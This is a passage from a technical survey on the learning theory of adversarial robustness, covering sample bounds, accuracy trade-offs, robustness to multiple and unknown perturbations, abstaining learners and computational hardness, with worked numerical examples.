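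This positive result covers any distribution in which changing one box never alters a form's probability by more than a fixed factor. The two-box example breaks this condition, because a form on which boxes 1 and 2 differ has probability zero.

### Taking the label from the original input

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the distribution and the perturbation sets. Their proof uses the corrupted-instance definition, in which the correct label for an altered input is the label of the original, and assumes that the learner knows the perturbation set of every input.

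The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that return "high" for numbers above a threshold and "low" for the rest have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers "high" and the larger "low". Linear classifiers that take $n$ numbers as input have VC dimension $n+1$.

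In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension leads to uniform convergence. With enough examples, the error rate on the sample is close to the true error rate for all classifiers in the class at once:

$$\sup_{h\in H}\big|\,\text{error on the sample}(h)-\text{true error}(h)\,\big|\le\epsilon .$$

The learner can then choose the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the sample. Researchers had tried to justify adversarial training in the same way, by showing that adversarial risk on the sample is close to the true adversarial risk. Montasser and colleagues show that this can fail even for a class of VC dimension 1.

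A small version of their construction uses 30 photographs, all of cats, with perturbation sets that don't overlap. Each classifier in the class labels everything "cat" except one altered copy of each of ten photographs. Every choice of ten photographs has its own classifier, and no two classifiers are wrong about the same altered copy. The VC dimension is 1 because no two copies can receive all four combinations of labels. If different classifiers mislabel the two copies, no classifier mislabels both, and if the same classifier mislabels them, they always have the same label.

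Suppose the data come from only 20 of the photographs, all equally common. One classifier has all its flaws on the other ten, so its adversarial risk is zero. A learner that has seen ten of the 20 can avoid every classifier that fails on those. But it still has to choose a classifier with ten flaws among the 20 photographs it hasn't seen, and it doesn't know which ten of these belong to the data. On average, five of the flaws fall on photographs that belong to the data, so the average adversarial risk is 5/20, or 25%, although the risk on the sample is zero.

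Larger versions of this construction require larger samples. Montasser and colleagues combine these versions into one class, still of VC dimension 1, for which no number of examples is enough if the learner must choose a classifier from the class.

An improper learner, which may output a classifier from outside the class, has no difficulty. Each altered copy fools at most one classifier, so a majority vote among any three labels everything "cat". Montasser and colleagues construct an improper learner for every class of finite VC dimension by combining classifiers in a vote.

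### Why the two theorems do not conflict

The definition of success accounts for much of the difference. If the distribution always produces the form $z$, no learner can determine which of the two rules is correct one change away from $z$, as the error-region definition requires. The corrupted-instance definition instead treats the label of $z$ as the right answer for every altered version. A learner can get that label from one example, and a classifier that always returns it has zero risk.

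The theorems also give different guarantees. Montasser and colleagues guarantee an adversarial risk close to that of the best classifier in the class, which may be high. In the two-box example, an attacker can change one box in a form with both ticked and one box in a form with both empty, making the two forms identical. If the two kinds of form are equally common and otherwise alike, every classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at least one half, so the theorem still holds but guarantees nothing useful.

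The class of all possible classifiers has infinite VC dimension, but in the extreme case of an attacker with no limit, only the constant classifiers can have an adversarial risk below 1, provided both labels occur. Montasser and colleagues use this case to show that a finite VC dimension, though sufficient for robust learning, is not necessary. The case also shows that a class can be "robustly learnable" even if the learner ends up with nothing useful.

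### Sample bounds in 2026

The 2019 learner could need a very large number of examples. The bound on that number depends on the product of the VC dimension $d$ and the dual VC dimension $d^*$, which is the VC dimension when inputs and classifiers swap roles. For some classes, $d^*$ is as large as $2^{d+1}-1$, or 2,047 when $d$ is 10.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed this factor in August. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) followed in September with an independent proof and a sharper result for the general case. The table shows how the number of examples grows, leaving out constants and the dependence on $\delta$.

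| Result | If the class contains a classifier with zero adversarial risk | In general |
|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | $dd^*/\epsilon$, times a logarithmic factor | $dd^*/\epsilon^2$, times logarithmic factors |
| Montasser, 2026 | $d/\epsilon$ | $d/\epsilon^2$, times logarithmic factors |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026 | $d/\epsilon$ | $d/\epsilon^2$ |
| Ordinary learning, with no attacker | $d/\epsilon$ | $d/\epsilon^2$ |

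Nobody can improve on the result in the third row by more than a constant factor, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can't change anything.

Both papers use bagging, an old method that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and lets them vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each voter gets a random subset that includes each example with probability one half. Training then picks the classifier in the class that an attacker can fool on the fewest examples in that subset. To fool the vote, the attacker needs a single altered input that at least half of the voters misclassify, which is much harder to find than one that fools a single voter.

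The proof for the first column is short. Suppose some classifier in the class has no adversarial errors on a set of $m$ examples.

1. Leave out one example, let voters trained on the others decide, and check whether some altered version of the missing example fools the vote. If so, call the example hard and fix one such version of it. Let $q$ be the number of hard examples.
2. A voter that kept a hard example is right about its altered version, because it was trained to be. At least half of the voters that did not keep it are wrong. Each altered version therefore fools at least a quarter of all possible voters, and it follows that at least one voter in 16 is wrong about a fifth or more of the $q$ versions.
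3. Because the VC dimension is $d$, the class can produce at most $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of errors on $q$ inputs when $q\ge d$. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from a share of at least $1/\big(16(eq/d)^d\big)$ of all voters.
4. A voter can produce that pattern only if it kept none of the examples where the pattern has an error. The share of voters that miss $q/5$ particular examples is $2^{-q/5}$. Hence

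$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

The left side grows exponentially with $q$ and the right side only polynomially, so $q$ can be at most $60d$. A left-out example has the same distribution as a new one, so the average adversarial risk of a vote trained on $m-1$ random examples is at most $60d/m$. For a class of VC dimension 10 and 100,000 examples, the bound is 0.6%.

Large neural networks have VC dimensions in the millions or more. For a VC dimension of ten million, this bound stays above 100% until the learner has 600 million examples. The corresponding bounds for ordinary learning are also far too loose for such networks. The theorem also assumes that the learner can find the classifier that is hardest to fool on each set of examples, which adversarial training only approximates. Montasser adds that, for some classes, a learner that relies on this step must perform it at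 least $d^*$ times, however many examples it has.

### One example or ten

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning in the distribution-free setting, where each is judged by its worst case over all distributions. Robust learning may still need more data on a particular distribution, because ordinary learning may be much easier there than in its worst case while robust learning is not.

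Schmidt and co-authors proved in 2018 that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning for some pairs of Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions. As Montasser and colleagues summarise the result, a fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, but robust learning needs at least on the order of $\sqrt d/\log d$.

A calculation for a simple learner shows why. Suppose an image has 10,000 entries, and the average image of one class is a pattern of 1s and −1s that the learner doesn't know. The average image of the other class is the same pattern with the signs reversed. Each entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the attacker may change every entry by up to 0.5. A classifier that uses the true pattern as its weights almost never errs, with or without an attack, so a robust classifier exists.

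A learner with one labelled example can use that image as its weights. The classifier then scores a new image by taking a weighted sum of its 10,000 entries. The noise in the weights mostly cancels out in this sum, and the classifier mislabels fewer than one image in 10,000. But an attacker can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes that sum larger instead of cancelling out. The typical score is 10,000 and the attack lowers it by about 20,000, so almost every attack succeeds. Averaging ten examples makes the weights less noisy, and the classifier then mislabels fewer than 0.5% of images under attack.

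Both numbers are far below the roughly 10,000 examples that the distribution-free bound would suggest for linear classifiers on these images. Robustness does require more examples here, but the worst-case comparison can't show this.

### A trade-off with accuracy

More data closes the gap in that example, but it doesn't help if the most accurate classifier is itself easy to fool. Gourdeau and colleagues note that robustness in the corrupted-instance sense can conflict with ordinary accuracy, citing Tsipras and co-authors (2019). The conflict was mild for the two Gaussian classes described earlier, with one reliable entry and 100 weak ones, but it can be severe in a similar distribution.

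Suppose an input's label is + or − with equal probability. The input's first entry is 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 100 other entries has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of only 0.3 in the direction of the label. A classifier that adds up these weak entries is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each entry by 0.6 can shift the averages of the weak entries to 0.3 in the wrong direction, so that the weak entries of a + input look exactly like those of a − input. This attacker can't change the sign of the first entry, so a classifier that uses only that sign is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

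No classifier can be highly accurate both with and without an attack. Without an attack, the first entry conflicts with the label that generated the weak entries in 5% of cases, and a highly accurate classifier must nearly always follow the weak entries in those cases. Under attack, the first entry and the weak entries conflict in this way in 95% of cases, 19 times as often. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19 times the ordinary error rate, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time without an attack is right at most 19% of the time under one.

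This limit depends on the distribution, not on how much data the designer has. The two concentric spheres described earlier, for example, impose no trade-off, because a rule exists that is both perfectly accurate and robust.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) studies the question for Gaussian inputs with arbitrary labels. It considers classifiers that, for every distance $r$, have at most a share $Kr$ of inputs within $r of the boundary between labels. Every linear classifier meets this condition with $K=1$. The paper's algorithm finds a classifier whose error is at most $\epsilon$ above the lowest error in this group, and only a share of order $Kr$ of inputs lies within the chosen distance $r$ of its boundary. An older method based on polynomials was equally accurate, but could put a large share of inputs very close to a boundary.

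So under Gaussian inputs, a learner doesn't have to give up robustness to match the best robust classifier. A classifier outside the group, with a longer and more convoluted boundary, might be more accurate, and the theorem doesn't rule out that matching it would require giving up some robustness. The algorithm's running time is impractical, with an exponent of roughly 100 when $K=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $r$ is small.

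### Accurate networks that are unstable

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* that, for a given network size, there are data on which every accurate network of that size is vulnerable but a larger one is stable. They interpret this result, one of the twelve theorems in the survey, as an explanation of why deep learning produces unstable classifiers, so the order of its quantifiers matters.

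The theorem starts with a true labelling $f$ from a special infinite family. For any limit on the attacker's change, however small, infinitely many distributions have the following property. For any network size and a large enough set of training and validation examples, with high probability some network of that size labels all the examples correctly. But for every network of that size, a single change that stays within the limit and affects at most two entries makes the output wrong on at least $q$ of the examples. A network of a different size correctly labels all the examples and every input within some small distance of them.

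"Large enough" means that the total number of examples is at least

$$C\,\big(q\,(N_1+1)(N_2+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big)^{3/2},$$

and also at least $C/p^3$, where $p$ is the allowed chance of failure. The $N$s are the numbers of units in the hidden layers, and the theorem does not give a value for the constant $C$. For two hidden layers of 100 units, the formula requires about a million times $C$ examples to guarantee one unstable example. To guarantee a thousand, it requires about 33 billion times $C$. The guaranteed number of unstable examples grows more slowly than the dataset, so their guaranteed share falls towards zero.

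For a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each, guaranteeing even one unstable example requires a dataset of about $10^{30}$ times $C$ examples. Unless $C$ is extremely small, no real dataset is large enough to meet this condition for a deep network of ordinary size.

The theorem's guarantee for the stable network is also limited. It covers only perturbations within a radius of $(Cn/p)^{-4}$, where $n$ is the number of training or validation examples, whichever is larger. With a million examples, $p=0.01$ and $C=1$, the radius is $10^{-32}$, far less than the rounding error in an ordinary computer.

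Bastounis and colleagues argue that nobody can remove the instability while the size of the network stays fixed, and that more training data may make it worse. This is true for their distributions. They claim that solving the problem requires a change of method, not that it is insoluble. One such change, which designers often make anyway, is to choose a larger network when more data arrive.

A follow-up, *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023), shows that size is not always the cause. It constructs data for which two networks of the same design both label every example correctly, but one is robust and the other is unstable on nearly half of the examples because its boundary passes through them. The usual measure, error on unaltered examples, is the same for both networks.

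But trying a few random changes would expose the bad network, because around each unstable example, a random change of the right size alters the label with probability at least $1-2^{-n}$ in $n$ dimensions. The paper suggests adversarial training as a possible remedy, but warns that checking every change may take too much computation. The theorem shows that some networks with no errors on the data are unstable, but not that training would produce one of them.

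### From a constructed distribution to a given dataset

One example is enough to prove a theorem that begins "there is a distribution such that", so the theorem doesn't establish whether few or many datasets resemble that example. Applying it to photographs or medical records requires showing that they share the property the proof relies on.

| Result | Property of the constructed data | What to check in a real dataset |
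|---|---|---|
| Gourdeau and colleagues | Two rules agree on nearly all the data but disagree one change away | Whether some features always occur together, and whether anyone can label inputs that separate them |
| The trade-off with accuracy | The attacker can reverse many weak clues that are very informative together | How much accuracy a classifier loses without those clues |
| The sample gap of Schmidt and co-authors | Noise in the learned weights hardly affects ordinary accuracy but helps the attacker | Whether accuracy under attack keeps rising with more examples |
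| Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić | The guaranteed distance between examples shrinks quickly as the dataset grows | How close differently labelled examples are, and whether the dataset is large enough for the theorem to apply |

In the theorem of Gourdeau and colleagues, the distribution may depend on how many examples the learner uses, and the correct rule may depend on the learner. A designer who happens to prefer the correct rule in the two-box example would succeed on those data. The theorem shows only that no learner succeeds in every case, so it can't be used to predict that a particular learner will fail on a particular dataset.

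Real networks show problems that some of these theorems would lead one to expect. Hanneke and Shaeiri point to robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training lowers the adversarial loss on the training examples but makes the network less robust on new ones. The cause could be a shortage of examples, the failure of uniform convergence, or a flaw in the training method. More data should help with the first, and a vote among several adversarially trained networks might help with the second. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose testing such votes in practice, but their paper contains no experiments.

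## Claims about every kind of perturbation

The sample bounds above assume that the learner knows exactly which changes the attacker may make. Designers rarely know this, and may expect only that the attacker will make changes people overlook, such as faint noise on every pixel, a few repainted pixels or a slight rotation. A guarantee against every attacker would have to hold for all of these.

A guarantee can't hold for every perturbation set, because one of those sets lets the attacker submit any input. But a classifier can withstand two kinds of change at once, as the linear classifier with weights 3 and 4 did for changes measured by Euclidean length and by largest entry. Any proof that two kinds of robustness are incompatible must therefore depend on the data and on the sizes of the changes.

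### When one kind of robustness excludes another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, construct such data. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input has $d+1$ entries:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

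The entry $x_0$ is a strong clue to the label. Each of the other entries is a weak clue, but together they are informative. The example of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy had this form, with $p_0=0.95$, $d=100$ and $\eta=0.3$.

A "noise" attacker may change every entry by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.6 in the example. A "spot" attacker may change entries by a total of 2, all in one place if it likes. The theorem is that a classifier's accuracies against the two attackers add up to at most 1:

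1. Take the inputs with label 1. The noise attacker lowers each weak clue by $2\eta$, so the weak clues look like those of label −1, while $x_0$ still points to label 1.
2. Take the inputs with label −1. The spot attacker reverses the sign of $x_0$, so it looks like that of label 1, while the weak clues still point to −1.
3. These two groups of altered inputs have exactly the same distribution. The classifier therefore answers "1" equally often on both, and each such answer is right for one group and wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged.

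The average error against the two attackers is therefore at least one half, the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. In the example, a classifier that reads only $x_0$ is right 95% of the time against the noise attacker and never against the spot attacker. A classifier that adds up the weak clues is right 99.7% of the time against the spot attacker and 0.1% of the time against the noise attacker.

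Robustness to one kind of change rules out robustness to the other only when each change is large enough to reverse the clues it targets. If the noise attacker may change each entry by only 0.1, adding up the weak clues gives 97.7% accuracy even when the attacker can choose either method for each input.

A second theorem concerns small rotations and shifts, which the paper models as moving $x_0$ to one of $N$ positions among the weak clues. If $x_0$ also varies slightly around its mean, the error averaged over this attacker and the noise attacker is at least one half minus a term of order $1/\sqrt N$. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give only 49 positions, so that term may not be negligible. Tramèr and Boneh add that their distributions are much simpler than real data and are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

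### Training against several attacks

They also measured the conflict on real images. They trained some networks to specialise in a single attack and others to resist several, then let the attacker choose the most damaging attack for each image. If one network matched every specialised network on its attack, and its failures under the different attacks fell on the same images, its accuracy would equal that of the weakest specialised network. The table compares this ideal with the best network they trained against several attacks.

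| Images | Attacks | Ideal | Achieved | Achieved against mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Largest entry, Euclidean, sum of changes | 71.8% | 52.4% | Not tested |
| MNIST | Largest entry, rotation and shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest entry, sum of changes | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest entry, rotation and shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

The training method caused part of the 19-point loss in the first row. Networks trained against largest-entry changes on MNIST learned to ignore faint pixels, which makes the gradient zero across the black background. A network trained only against largest-entry changes kept 78.1% accuracy under a gradient-based Euclidean attack, but 14.0% under one that used no gradients. The jointly trained networks had the same flaw, so the attacks used to train them missed many adversarial examples.

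On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images and fell short only on new ones. The shortfall could come from too few training examples or from a real conflict.

The last column concerns an attacker who divides the budget, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed noise. For a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of pixel change does no more damage than the worse of the two alone, because each lowers the score in proportion to its share of the budget. This doesn't hold for rotations, and mixing them with noise lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by another 21 points. Separate guarantees for two perturbation sets therefore don't cover their combinations.

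### Classifiers that ignore real changes

Demanding robustness to very large changes, in the hope of covering every perturbation, can make a classifier keep its label even when an attacker has altered an image so that people would label it differently. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrate such attacks in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the robust classifiers still labelled it a 3.

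They altered 100 MNIST digits automatically and 50 by hand, changing each pixel by up to 0.4, and asked 40 people to label a mixture of altered and original digits. They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that limit. The network gave the automatically altered digits their original labels 96% of the time, but its answers matched people's labels only 63% of the time. Its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time on the digits altered by hand.

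The certificates are correct, since the network's label stays the same. But it is wrong to assume that a change of 0.4 per pixel never alters the digit. Such a change can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.4 and lower a white one from 1 to 0.6, which leaves little of the original contrast.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore the shape of a digit and still do well on ordinary tests because standard datasets contain clues that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and is hardly affected by changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Shifting and rotating the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it.

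Choosing a smaller limit prevents some errors but leaves others possible. Suppose the nearest image with a different true label is at distance 3 from a photograph, and another image with the same label as the photograph is at distance 5. A classifier that is robust only up to 2 may mislabel the image at distance 5, while one that is robust up to 4 must mislabel the image at distance 3. Only a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would avoid this trade-off. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because the nearest labelled image would then always give the right answer. The usual distances fall far short of this. On one ImageNet photograph, a Euclidean change of 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

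They conclude that robustness within a fixed distance may be "inherently futile" as a route to robustness against arbitrary adversarial examples. I think the argument only rules out using one large radius for every image. It doesn't rule out robust classifiers, because a classifier that always agreed with people would make neither kind of mistake. Small radii can cause problems too, since even networks trained with radii below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than an undefended network.

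### Attacks the designer did not foresee

Sometimes the designer trains against one perturbation set $S$ and the attacker then uses a larger set $T$. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal study how much the loss can grow. Let $h(x)$ be the list of scores that the network gives an image, and suppose the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the distance between two such lists. In its simplest form, the bound is

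$$\text{loss}_T-\text{loss}_S\;\le\;\rho\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|\Big].$$

The inequality holds because the worst images in $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ both belong to $T(x)$, so their scores can't differ by more than the maximum on the right. The average of that maximum is the network's variation over $T$.

Nobody can measure variation over a set they don't know. Training can reduce variation only over $S$, so the designer has to assume that a network with low variation over $S$ also has low variation over $T$. That assumption isn't safe when we know nothing about the attacker.

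In practice the method helps a little, but the resulting network is still not robust to unforeseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against Euclidean changes labelled 66.7% of images correctly under the attack it had trained against, but only 0.3% when the attacker could also choose among several other attacks. Adding a penalty on variation raised these figures to 68.9% and about 9%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.5% to 85.8%.

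### Learning from an attacker

If the learner has no information about the perturbation set, more data may be useless. Suppose the inputs are a million positions on a line, but the data contain only the leftmost, labelled "low", and the rightmost, labelled "high". The attacker can move the leftmost input to any position up to some boundary, and the rightmost to any position beyond it. A threshold at the boundary has zero adversarial risk, but the learner can't locate the boundary from examples of only these two inputs. With a threshold anywhere else, the attacker can get one of the two inputs mislabelled, so the risk is at least one half if both are equally common.

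Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, ask what kind of access to the attacker would be enough. The answer depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is defined for a learner that predicts labels one at a time and sees the right answer after each prediction. It is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best such learner, if some classifier in the class fits all the answers. For thresholds among a million positions it is about 20, because the learner can halve the remaining range with each mistake. For thresholds on the real line it is infinite, even though their VC dimension is 1.

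| Access to the attacker | What the learner can guarantee | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A program that finds a successful change whenever one exists | Adversarial risk close to the best in the class | Classes of infinite Littlestone dimension |
| An attack program that may miss some changes | Low error against that program | Any guarantee against a stronger program |
| A live attacker, with the true label revealed after each attempt | A limit on the total number of successful attacks | Knowing when those attacks will come |

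A simple learner runs the perfect attack program on each of its examples. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner updates the classifier using the altered input and its correct label. It continues until no attack succeeds on any example. If the class contains a classifier with zero adversarial risk, the number of updates is at most the Littlestone dimension.

No learner can avoid this dependence altogether. Montasser and colleagues proved that, for the million positions, any learner needs at least about ten requests, even if it knows the data distribution perfectly. On the real line, no finite number of requests is enough. But for a learner that knows the perturbation set, a finite VC dimension is sufficient.

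Someone still has to write the perturbation set into the perfect attack program, and Montasser and colleagues note that finding the worst change is generally intractable even for simple sets. A designer who worries about several known sets can build one program for each and consult them in turn. But the guarantee is relative to the best classifier in the class, and on Tramèr and Boneh's data even that classifier errs half the time.

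The guarantee for a live attacker comes closest to the literal meaning of "attacker-independent". It holds for any perturbation set and any attacker, including one who adapts, as long as the class contains a classifier with zero adversarial risk. The number of successful attacks never exceeds the Littlestone dimension. For example, a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights and an offset. If each is stored in 32 bits, there are at most $2^{98{,}336}$ such classifiers, so the attacker can succeed at most 98,336 times, a limit few people would accept for a car's braking system.

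### A known family of perturbation sets

A designer may know that the attacker makes small Euclidean changes but not how small. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies this intermediate case. The true perturbation set belongs to a known family, and the learner must succeed whichever member it is.

If the family of perturbation sets is nested, as Euclidean balls of different sizes are, examples alone can be enough. The learner picks the largest set for which some classifier in the class makes no adversarial errors on the examples. The true set also meets this condition, so the chosen set is at least as large, and any classifier robust to it is also robust to the true one. This works for every class of finite VC dimension, but only if the class contains a classifier with zero adversarial risk.

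A family of two shows why that condition matters. Suppose a quarter of inputs are A, with label 1, and the rest are C, with label 0. The attacker can turn A into a third input, B, and may or may not be able to turn C into B as well. The learner has to choose a label for B:

| Label for B | Risk if only A can become B | Risk if A and C can both become B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

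The best label depends on what the attacker can do, and no number of examples of A and C reveals that. A single query to a perfect attack program reveals whether the attacker can turn C into B. Lechner and colleagues prove that such a program is enough for robust learning with every nested family and every class of finite VC dimension, even if the class has infinite Littlestone dimension. If a zero-risk classifier exists, the program is also enough for a few nested families combined, such as balls under several measures of distance.

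Even the perfect program is not enough for less orderly families. Suppose the data are two points, −3 with label 1 and 3 with label 0, and the attacker can move each towards the other by an unknown amount without the two ranges meeting. The right threshold may be anywhere between −3 and 3, and no finite number of requests to the program can locate it exactly.

A learner that can abstain solves this problem without any access to the attacker. It answers 1 up to −3 and 0 from 3 onwards, and gives no answer in between. It still labels both original inputs correctly, and an attacker can't get a wrong answer by moving either one. Lechner and colleagues count abstaining on an altered input as a success, but abstaining on an unaltered one as an error.

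In the general method, the learner answers only when every classifier in its class that fits the examples gives the same label. If the class contains a classifier with zero adversarial risk, that classifier also fits the examples, so any label the learner gives to an altered input is correct. The learner doesn't need to know anything about the perturbation set. The only drawback is that it abstains on some ordinary inputs, about one in 5,000 for thresholds with 10,000 examples.

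The abstention rate is low only for classes with a finite disagreement coefficient, in which all the classifiers that nearly agree with a given one differ from it only within one small region. Intervals do not have this property. Suppose numbers inside some unknown interval have label 1 and all others have label 0, and every training example has label 0. The interval could lie in the gap between any two neighbouring examples, so the learner abstains on every number it hasn't seen.

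### Arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (2020), by Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser, avoids this difficulty by letting the learner see the unlabeled test inputs before it answers. The attacker may choose these inputs freely, without a perturbation set. The theorem assumes only that the correct labels follow some rule in a class of VC dimension $d$.

With $n$ labelled examples and $n$ test inputs, the learner proceeds as follows:

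1. It chooses a classifier $h$ from the class that fits all the labelled examples.
2. It looks for another classifier that also fits them but disagrees with $h$ on more than $\epsilon n$ of the test inputs it has not yet rejected. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree.
3. It repeats the search until no such classifier remains, and then answers with $h$ on everything it has not rejected.

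When the search ends, the learner gives wrong answers on at most $\epsilon n$ test inputs. The true rule fits the labelled examples, so the search would have continued if $h$ had disagreed with that rule on more than $\epsilon n$ accepted inputs. For intervals, the learner rejects a gap only if unusually many test inputs fall into it, so it no longer abstains on everything.

It remains to show that the learner rejects few ordinary inputs. The rejected region contains none of the labelled examples. Suppose we draw $2n$ ordinary inputs and randomly divide them into training examples and fresh inputs. For any fixed region, the probability that it contains no training examples but at least $\epsilon n$ fresh inputs is at most $2^{-\epsilon n}$, because every input in the region would have to land in the fresh half. There are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds, and the VC dimension limits how many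 different regions they can produce. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner therefore rejects fewer than $\epsilon n$ of the fresh inputs if

$$\epsilon n\;\ge\;d\left(\frac1\epsilon+1\right)\log_2\frac{2en}{d}+\log_2\frac1\delta .$$

For a class of VC dimension 10, with a million labelled examples and a million test inputs, $\epsilon$ can be 1.4% with a 1% chance of failure. The learner then gets at most 1.4% of the test inputs wrong, whoever chose them, and rejects fewer than 1.4% of ordinary inputs.

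The limit on rejections covers only ordinary inputs. Montasser and colleagues point out that the learner may abstain on most of the test inputs if they are adversarial. The method also doesn't suit a system that must respond to each input as it arrives.

The guarantee also requires far more data than ordinary learning, since $\epsilon$ falls roughly with $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead of $d/n$. A better algorithm can't change this. Suppose there are a million equally common inputs, and the true rule labels ten of them 1 and the rest 0. A million random examples miss about 37% of the inputs, including on average about four of the ten. An attacker can then fill the test set with 2,000 of the missed inputs, including those four.

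The learner can't distinguish the four from the others. If it answers 0 on all 2,000, it is wrong on 0.2% of the test set. If it rejects them all, it rejects 0.2% of ordinary inputs. If it rejects only some, its error rate on the test set and its rejection rate on ordinary inputs still add up to 0.2% on average. For other values of $d$ and $n$, the same construction gives a sum of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d=10$ and a million examples, that is about 300 times $d/n$, the rate for ordinary learning.

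## Claims about what can be computed

A learner can have enough examples to identify a robust classifier and still not have enough time to find it. Suppose a class contains $2^{100}$ classifiers, and one of them has zero adversarial risk. With about 7,400 examples, there is a 99% chance that every classifier with a risk above 1% fails on at least one example. The learner can then pick any classifier with no failures. But at a billion classifiers per second, testing them all would take about 40 trillion years.

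*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves a general version of this bound, in which the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. It lists four possible reasons why known methods fail to produce robust classifiers: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too many examples, learning one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right method yet. It then constructs a task for which computation is the obstacle, at least for a large group of learning methods. An algorithm counts as efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

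### A pattern hidden in a few directions

The task uses two distributions that are hard to tell apart by averaging. In a small version, A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, while B is 0 with probability 2/3 and $\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, mean square 1 and mean cube 0, like a standard normal variable. They first differ in the mean fourth power, which is 1 for A and 3 for B. But the closest values of A and B, 1 and $\sqrt3$, are 0.73 apart.

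Each input starts as 10,000 entries of Gaussian noise. Along each of 100 fixed directions, all at right angles to one another, a draw from A replaces the noise if the label is 0, and a draw from B replaces it if the label is 1. Two inputs with different labels then differ by at least 0.73 in each of these directions, so they are at least 7.3 apart. Someone who knows the directions can measure the values along them and label an input correctly after any Euclidean change up to 3.6.

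The inputs look like pure noise to a learner who doesn't know the directions, although in this small version the learner could find them by averaging fourth powers. Bubeck and colleagues therefore use distributions that match the normal distribution in more of these averages as the number of entries $d$ grows. This brings the values of A and B closer together, so the robust classifier tolerates only smaller changes. The size of change it tolerates can still grow almost as fast as $\sqrt{\log d}$, while a typical input has length about $\sqrt d$.

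Their proof covers learners in the statistical-query model, which never see individual examples. Such a learner names a function, such as whether entry 5 is larger than entry 9, and receives its average for each label, with a small error. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, fits this model because it relies on averages over many examples. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. There are exponentially many possible sets of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another.
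2. For all but a tiny fraction of these sets, the answer to any one query is almost the same as for pure noise.
3. Each query therefore rules out very few sets, and the learner needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are extremely accurate.

So far, learning is hard even without an attacker. Bubeck and colleagues make learning without an attacker easy by adding to each input an entry that is 0 for one label and a small number $\rho$ for the other. A learner that uses this entry labels every unaltered input correctly. But an attacker who can change the entry by $\rho$ makes it useless. The correct label is still that of the original input, so the learner then has to find the hidden directions.

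This result needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only statistical-query learners, not methods that look at individual examples, such as the nearest-neighbour rule. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for all efficient algorithms, because the only problems they know of that are exponentially hard for statistical queries but easy for other methods involve linear equations over finite fields, where arithmetic wraps around as on a clock.

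### Tasks built from cryptography

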